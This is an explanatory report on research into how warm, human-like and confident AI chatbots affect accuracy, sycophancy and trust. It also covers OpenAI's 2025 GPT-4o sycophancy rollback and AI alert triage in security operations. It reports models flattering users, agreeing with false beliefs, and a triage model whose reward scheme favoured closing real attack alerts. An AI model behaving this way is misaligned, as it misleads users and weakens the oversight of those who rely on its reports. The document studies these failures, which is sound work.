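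In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. Its warm version began each answer with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, emotional words and an offer to explore the topic further. People could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

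When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = 0.03). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm chatbot. When the chatbot was right, the warm style raised the odds of agreement by almost as much, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot was right, rather than specifically worse at noticing errors.

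The warm style had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one. Warmth also made no clear difference to whether people checked its answers. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, as 82 people visited websites without AI answers for all six questions and 63 never did.

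One result at p = 0.03 among several tests of warmth could be a fluke, but it is consistent with Liao and Sundar's finding, even though the difference in style was modest. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

In the studies above, the chatbot's style changed but its information stayed the same. Training a model to be warmer, however, may also change what it says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

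The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations and compared it with the original on four sets of questions.

| Question set | Subject | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
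| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points after the researchers controlled for differences between models and question sets. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was 60%. The rise of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract presumably refers to particular models and conditions, since all four averages in the table are lower.

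In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research (2026), most models correctly dismiss the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

The gap between warm and original models also depended on the feelings users expressed. It widened from 7.43 to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and narrowed to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

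The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." All the models made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion. In one illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees. Agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it.

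Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth in conversation to be kind, so a model that learns their kind wording may learn the softening too. People who rate answers during training may also prefer warmth to correctness when the two conflict.

Fine-tuning for any style can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether something other than warmth caused the errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors to 6.99 points.

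As the most important check, the researchers also trained cold versions of GPT-4o, Llama-70b and Qwen-32b, fine-tuning them on the same conversations but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The conversations and the training procedure therefore can't explain the errors in the warm versions of those three models. However, the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways besides warmth, and the researchers didn't run this check on the two smallest models.

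### Is warmth or retraining to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a different control. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with ChatGPT's original replies as the control and once with warm rewrites. If warmth is what makes the models less accurate, training on the original replies should reduce accuracy much less. The table averages their results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three of the question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

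| Model | Accuracy lost with original replies | Accuracy lost with warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 9.0 points | 5.3 points |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues think the main cause is a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of long, casual conversations, and the tests, which consisted of single factual questions. When they instead used 4,803 training examples chosen to resemble the test questions, warm training barely changed accuracy on these three sets.

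The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues used about a tenth as many conversations as Shi and colleagues, and their cold control covered only models with at least 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. Retraining could therefore explain most of the errors in small models, and warmth could explain more of the errors in large ones. Testing this would require running both controls on the same models.

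Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth reduces accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, even without retraining. Chattier wording may explain some of that drop, because the scoring required answers to match a reference closely. Ibrahim and colleagues also found losses from instructions alone, but these were smaller and less consistent than the losses from training.

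A third version of the training used a different tone for each kind of question: direct for mathematics, firm against false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Shi and colleagues compared this version with uniform warmth on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The varied-tone models were more honest in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. So even if warmth isn't the main reason for factual errors, using it everywhere may make a model less willing to disagree.

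Other recent experiments show that the link between warmth and sycophancy varies:

- *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable personas on 13 small and medium-sized open models. Some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, became much more sycophantic, while others were barely affected or went the other way.
- *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) changed a model's internal activity directly. Pushing it away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers had tried to separate the two traits mathematically.
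- *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary warmth training made models comply with more harmful requests, whereas another training method made them both warmer and safer.

The last result also differs from that of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Taken together, these experiments suggest that warmth and sycophancy often occur in the same model, but that developers can at least partly separate them.

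None of these studies retrained a current leading model. The most capable model Ibrahim and colleagues used was GPT-4o, and developers now use more elaborate training than a few thousand rewritten replies. The original finding may still apply to companion or counselling chatbots that small companies build by fine-tuning an existing model, since these companies probably use similar methods.

### Private disclosure and emotional dependence

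People seem to share about as much personal information with machines as with other people. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found strong evidence for no difference in the studies they pooled. That doesn't show whether people would share more with a more human-like machine. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues came closer to testing this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. The most human-like chatbot led people to write more, but longer messages about food don't necessarily reveal more personal information. Kadambi and colleagues point out that people who confide in a chatbot as a friend are sharing the information with the company that runs it.

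The same experiments offer only early signs of emotional dependence. Kadambi and colleagues found that making a chatbot warmer made participants feel closer to it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like versions made Brazilians more likely, and Japanese participants less likely, to see the AI as a friend. Both studies measured feelings within a session, but dependence presumably takes weeks or months to develop. Kadambi and colleagues cite a longer study in which people who saw a chatbot as more human also reported greater changes in how they related to other people. This is a correlation, and people whose relationships were already changing may have been more inclined to see the chatbot as human.

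### The case for a human-like style

Many people like talking to a human-like system. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. Making Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot warmer also raised its usefulness ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Conversation can also save effort. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used both Bing's chatbot and its ordinary search engine for 24 tasks. On every task, they were more satisfied with the chatbot. They needed fewer clicks and less time with it, and felt more successful, although they did no better. In another study, people who checked claims with a chatbot were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate. These comparisons support conversation as a way to get information, which doesn't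 require a chatbot to use emojis or claim to have feelings.

Letting users control the style may make them more comfortable. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders while talking to it about stress, a nightmare or a difficult team project. Participants wanted different personalities for different tasks and trusted the chatbot more afterwards. They all had the sliders, so the increase in trust may have come partly from getting used to the chatbot.

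A warm manner might also encourage someone to ask about an embarrassing symptom or admit that they are struggling. This could be the most important benefit, since people can't benefit from an accurate answer if they never ask the question. But the participants in these experiments were recruited to talk to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether a warmer one would lead people to seek help when they otherwise wouldn't.

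A chatbot may not need to be warm all the time to provide these benefits. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it achieved its best score on TriviaQA and scored only about 1 point lower in mathematics. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Even with the best of their eight sets of instructions, the model gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a test designed to elicit such answers.

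## Do companies gain by making AI sound surer and more human?

Companies probably gain something, at least in the short term, from a chatbot that is warm and agrees with its users. There is much less evidence that they gain from one that sounds surer. Critics often treat these as a single commercial incentive, with an argument that runs as follows:

1. Users prefer confident, warm answers.
2. Those preferences bring better ratings, more returning users and more sales.
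3. Companies therefore train and select models for what users prefer.
4. The models end up sounding surer and warmer than they should.

The experiments described so far give mixed results on users' preferences. Kim and colleagues' participants were less willing to use a system that said "I'm not sure", but they didn't mind one that said "It's not clear". Most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants wanted a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used.

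### Would users leave a chatbot that said "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield thinks companies gain by making AI sound sure. In September 2025 he responded to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues in an article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, people used to confident answers would soon abandon it. He added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, because a system has to consider several possible answers, and that this would be expensive for a service handling millions of questions a day.

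Xing predicts an exodus of users, and his evidence is an air-quality project he works on in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with confident ones, even when the confident readings were wrong. He gives no figures, and ignoring a pollution display is different from switching to a competitor. The 30% figure is also not a measurement of how often ChatGPT would need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues' theory applies to arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays, while many people use chatbots to rewrite an email or explain an idea.

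The point about computation is better supported, but it depends on the method. Asking a model the same question ten times and comparing the answers takes about ten times as much computation as asking once. Reading the probabilities the model has already computed takes almost no extra computation, though they are often a poor guide to accuracy.

Some customers will also pay for more computation if it makes answers more reliable. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe o3-pro, a slower model that the company released to subscribers in June 2025 for questions "where reliability matters more than speed". But in January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of another model, GPT-5.2, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. That change concerned speed rather than hedging, but it fits Xing's broader point that users can like what is also cheap to run, at the expense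 of answer quality.

### How users rate flattering answers

The best evidence on what makes people return to an AI is about agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

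The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version in one of the imagined-conflict experiments and in the live chat. All the scales have about seven points.

| | Imagined conflict | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
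| Belief that they had been in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Across the experiments, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In both experiments in the table, they also rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair", so many apparently mistook its agreement for independent judgement.

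The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told one live chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want to return to the second. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. The experiments also measured only whether participants intended to come back, not whether they did.

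A friendly, human-like tone did not clearly change how people rated the answers or whether they would return. It only slightly changed how moral they thought the AI was. Believing that a human had written the reply made people rate it higher and want to return more, but a company can't honestly tell users that a human wrote an AI's reply.

Flattery was also common in deployed models. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies, including GPT-5, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The researchers conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it drives engagement. They infer this from users' ratings, and the study didn't examine how companies make decisions.

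### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

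In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI wrote that it trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial in isolation, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

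A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training starts to favour flattery once the weight rises above one third. At 0.4, the scores become 0.68 and 0.72. This can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so outsiders can't tell how close the earlier versions were to such a threshold.

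The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' approval.

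This is direct evidence that a company optimised for what users liked and got a more sycophantic model. But the account is OpenAI's own, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI hasn't shown what would have happened without the thumbs-up signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

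The episode is weaker evidence that companies gain from sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests track usage as well as ratings, but it published no figures for either, and it withdrew the update after only a few days. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### What public leaderboards reward

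Developers also compete for first impressions in public. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates a strength for each model from the votes. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

In August 2024 the site's researchers added a term for differences in style, s:

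P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b + s))

The style term covered answer length, which mattered most, and the use of headings, bold text and lists. When style was taken into account, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Some of the adjustment may have been unfair, because a longer answer can also contain more useful information.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model optimised for conversation, which reached second place on the leaderboard with long, chatty answers full of emojis. The public version later ranked around 32nd. The two may have differed in more than style, but the gap suggests that a company can gain a lot of publicity by tuning a model for voters.

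Both cases show that voters have rewarded long, well-formatted and perhaps chatty answers, but neither tested epistemic markers such as hedges. The preference data that Zhou and colleagues analysed suggest only a small preference for answers without hedges.

### Warmth as a product feature

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone repeatedly since the GPT-4o episode, not always in the same direction. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI responded by making it "warmer and friendlier". The table lists later changes, taken from OpenAI's release notes and two Axios articles, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) and *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

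| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 gets a more conversational tone and new presets, including Friendly, Candid and Quirky |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| Early March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" |
| Mid-March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
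| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more personalised and uses fewer unnecessary emojis |

OpenAI openly wants ChatGPT to be pleasant company, and described the GPT-5.1 updates as making it "more enjoyable to talk to". TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, broadly agreed with a user who called humanity the new model's most distinguishing characteristic. Competition seems to matter too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* links the personality settings to Altman's "code red", an internal push to improve ChatGPT as Google's Gemini gained ground.

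Some users clearly care about a chatbot's personality, but it is hard to say how many. Users protested loudly when they lost GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would finally remove the model from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protest alone probably overstated the model's appeal, but the 0.1% figure understates it, because by then people had to pay for access and select the model themselves.

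Users can now adjust much of ChatGPT's manner themselves. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default personality can't suit everyone. The help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with the options More, Default and Less, but none for how readily ChatGPT should admit doubt. Users who want to change that have to think to ask for it in their own written instructions.

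The GPT-5.3 update is the most relevant to stated confidence and the hardest to judge. OpenAI said it was responding to user feedback and removing "unnecessary" caveats. Removing a caveat helps the user if the answer is correct but takes away a warning if it is wrong. In the release notes, OpenAI described the new model as more accurate but didn't say whether caveats were removed more often from correct answers or wrong ones.

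### Demonstrations of professional tools

*Confident and Wrong*, an essay in the newsletter The First 72 Hours, similarly accuses security software vendors of racing to make AI sound surer and more human because a system that admits doubt "demos worse". It names no vendors and cites no sales figures or tests, so the claim is an opinion.

The mechanism is plausible, however. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and hedges in 20%, and a vendor demonstrates it on ten typical cases. The chance that the buyer sees at least one hedge is

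1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

and the chance that the buyer sees at least one error is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A buyer may not recognise an error in a demonstration, and a vendor who picks the cases can avoid showing one. The same tool without hedges would therefore look better in most demonstrations while making the same mistakes. Over the next 1,000 cases, the buyer would face about 50 errors with no warning and would usually bear the consequences.

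A buyer can remove much of this advantage by testing the tool on a few hundred old cases with known outcomes. The buyer can then see the tool's errors as easily as its hedges, and check whether it hedges on the cases it gets wrong. The incentive to sound sure should be strongest where buyers can't or don't run such a test.

### Pressure to be more careful

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid overconfidence and excessive warmth, including legal risk. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities* describes OpenAI as under scrutiny from lawyers and regulators after several lawsuits over suicides, with users arguing about how it had changed GPT-5's style in response. Those lawsuits mainly give companies a reason to limit emotional dependence and harmful agreement, and less reason to prevent confident factual errors such as a wrong date.

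Paying customers also give companies a reason to make AI more accurate. In August 2026, OpenAI updated the model for its Plus and Pro subscribers "to be more reliable with facts", according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats. OpenAI evidently thinks accuracy helps to sell subscriptions.

But customers who pay for reliability don't necessarily get wording that reflects how likely each answer is to be right, because a company can make its model more accurate without making it hedge more. If a model states everything plainly and users take this as near certainty, raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% roughly halves its overconfidence, the gap between how sure it sounds and how often it is right. Users benefit because they see half as many errors. The remaining errors still look exactly like the right answers,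 though, and users who have learned to trust the model may check less often.

Reputation gives a company a reason to act once a problem becomes obvious. The flattery in GPT-4o was easy to notice and share on social media, and OpenAI reversed it within days. Ordinary overconfidence is harder to see because each user encounters only a few errors and may never recognize them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

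Both companies' published policies tell their models to admit uncertainty. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and it should be more explicit when the stakes are high. It should use everyday phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless asked for them.

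The ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, and a model needs the distances to decide when to hedge. Suppose that a hedge costs c when the answer is right and saves b when it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, hedging is worthwhile if

(1 − p)·b > p·c, or p < b/(b + c)

If hedging a wrong answer does three times as much good as hedging a right one does harm, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 75% sure. If the good and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. A developer that worries mainly about annoying its users will choose a low threshold and can still follow the ranking.

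The section on uncertainty in OpenAI's Model Spec is a guideline, the lowest of the document's five levels of authority, so a business that builds a product on the model can override it. The rules against lying and sycophancy rank one level higher. Under the Model Spec, a model may not proactively escalate emotional closeness or undermine the user's relationships with other people. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

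Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. The honesty section, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, says Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated", among other qualities. Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also describes the risk of Claude being unhelpful or "overly cautious" as just as real as the risk of it being harmful or dishonest, in a line quoted in hugobowne's notes on *Claude’s Constitution*.

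Written policies don't guarantee behaviour. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) later used 596 test prompts to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and used one of its own models as the grader. The test also averages fewer than three prompts for each of its 225 requirements, so the overall score is little guide to how well the models hedge.

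### Intent, neglect or measurement?

The warmth is intentional. OpenAI has announced friendlier versions, offered them as settings and promoted the result. It has also reduced warmth when users disliked it, so the company seems to be aiming for a personality that people enjoy rather than as much warmth as possible.

The way developers measure models is the better explanation for overconfidence and sycophancy. Both companies' policies oppose them, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that anyone wanted a sycophantic model. Developers can easily measure whether a user liked an answer, voted for it or came back, and whether a model got a test question right. But a user who believes a wrong answer may press thumbs-up, and the error then goes unrecorded. The accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise don't penalise confident errors either.

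Neglect explains why known measurement problems lasted. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before April 2025 but hadn't included it in release tests, and managers overruled the testers who noticed something odd. Neglect is a weaker excuse once a company knows that its ratings reward flattery, because continuing to rely on them is then a choice rather than a mistake. Outsiders could judge this better if developers published how often users accepted wrong answers before and after each change of tone.

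## What happens when overconfident AI output enters security operations?

Security teams now use AI to close alerts, explain evidence and draft reports, and a wrong answer in any of these tasks can leave an attacker undisturbed. Analysts miss more attacks when an AI wrongly labels the activity as harmless. It is much less clear whether a confident tone adds to the harm, because no security study seems to have varied the tone while keeping the errors the same.

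### From alert to incident report

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection software raises an alert when activity looks suspicious, such as one account logging in from two distant countries within an hour. Most alerts are false alarms, so junior analysts triage them first. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a 14-month field study, describes a university SOC where analysts review each alert, gather evidence from logs and security tools, decide whether the activity is harmless or needs escalating, and write up the result. More senior staff investigate escalated cases to find out what the attacker did. The team then contains the attack, for example by locking an account or isolating a server, and reports to managers, customers and sometimes the public.

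AI now acts or advises at each stage. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 security operations centre (SOC) staff at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. One company with more than 150,000 employees used an LLM to triage the two-countries alerts, and another SOC used one to write incident reports. Most interviewees wanted AI to assist with decisions rather than make them. They disagreed about containment. One analyst thought automated action was too risky, while another would rather lock an innocent user's account overnight than respond too late.

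The strongest current models are very capable at security work. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders. But triage also requires local knowledge. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the backup schedule.

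### When 99.9% is really 99.7%

Small errors in stated confidence matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose a SOC has 10,000 alerts, of which 50 are real attacks. Its AI closes 9,000 alerts as harmless with a stated accuracy of 99.9%, which implies 9 missed attacks. If the true figure is 99.7%, the AI has missed 27, more than half of all the attacks.

| Share of closures that are correct | Attacks missed | Share of all 50 attacks |
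|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (stated) | 9 | 18% |
| 99.7% (true) | 27 | 54% |
| 99.5% (closing alerts at random) | 45 | 90% |

Nearly every alert is harmless, so an AI that closed 9,000 alerts at random would be right 99.5% of the time. Being right 99.7% of the time therefore sounds excellent but is a poor result, only 0.2 percentage points better than chance.

The SOC would also struggle to discover the problem. If analysts rechecked 1,000 of the closed alerts, they would expect to find one attack at the stated rate and three at the true rate. Even at the true rate, they would have nearly a one-in-five chance of finding no more than one attack and concluding that the stated rate was correct.

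### How AI triage loses attacks

Two tests from late 2026 found heavy losses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on a replay of four days of recorded activity from a network under attack. The model had to triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. It received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating it.

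Of the five common ways of organising the investigation that were tested, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated self-checking, the single pass did best, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst approach closed 70.2%. But by the published figures, about 92% of the single pass's closures were correct, again because most alerts were harmless.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. In one approach, where each search result guided the next search, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The model treated empty results as grounds for closing an alert without finding out whether nothing had happened or it had looked in the wrong place.

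Asking the model to reconsider made its decisions less accurate overall. When it reviewed them, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. When it wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one AI agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier approaches. Only about a dozen of the alerts it sent were false alarms.

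That result is less impressive than it looks because two types of alert, both about failed requests to a web server, made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated those two types and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms. The benchmark is good at exposing poor practices, such as trusting an empty search, but it doesn't show that the new system can handle difficult attacks.

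*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a greater variety of attacks in a simulation modelled on Google's infrastructure. Conventional software first combined weak signals into alerts and detected 39 attacks. An LLM then decided which alerts analysts would see. It removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks (31%) with Gemini 4 and for 17 (44%) with the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

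The models drew the wrong conclusion from real records. Every event they cited was in the evidence, so an analyst who checked the citations would have found no errors in them.

### A confidence threshold that never stopped anything

Canale's system also shows that stated confidence can fail as a safeguard. The model gave a confidence score with each verdict, and a "benign" verdict at 0.7 or above closed the alert. Canale tried a stricter rule that required 0.9 and barred the model from closing the alerts that earlier software had scored as riskiest. With flash-lite, this rule recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks.

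The 0.9 threshold had no effect on the small models that Canale trained specifically for triage, because they output a confidence of exactly 0.9 with every answer, the same number as in all their training examples. In a SOC using such a model, the threshold would look sensible but never stop a closure. Canale recommends calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but didn't test this.

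Reinforcement learning made one of these models worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks. Before it, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types missing from its training data. After it, the figure was between 43% and 86% in six training runs. The scoring may explain why. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm, lost 1 for closing an attack, gained half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and got nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average scores are

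closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

so closing pays whenever p is below 0.4. Few security managers would knowingly close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Canale couldn't confirm that this incentive caused the change, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

Limiting the model's authority worked better. In Canale's final design, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts regardless of the model's confidence, so only 25 of the 127 detected attacks depended on its verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 23. These results come from one researcher's simulations, which had more complete logs than most real organisations have.

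### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

Human reviewers may miss these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, finds signs of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

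The best evidence from security comes from a Microsoft trial of a Microsoft product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the verdict of an AI agent from Microsoft's Security Copilot range and could open its short explanation. A control group saw no AI output. (A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but not its verdicts.)

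The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email that it appeared to flag, each with a plausible explanation.

| Email and AI verdict | Right with AI verdict | Right without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% |
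| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

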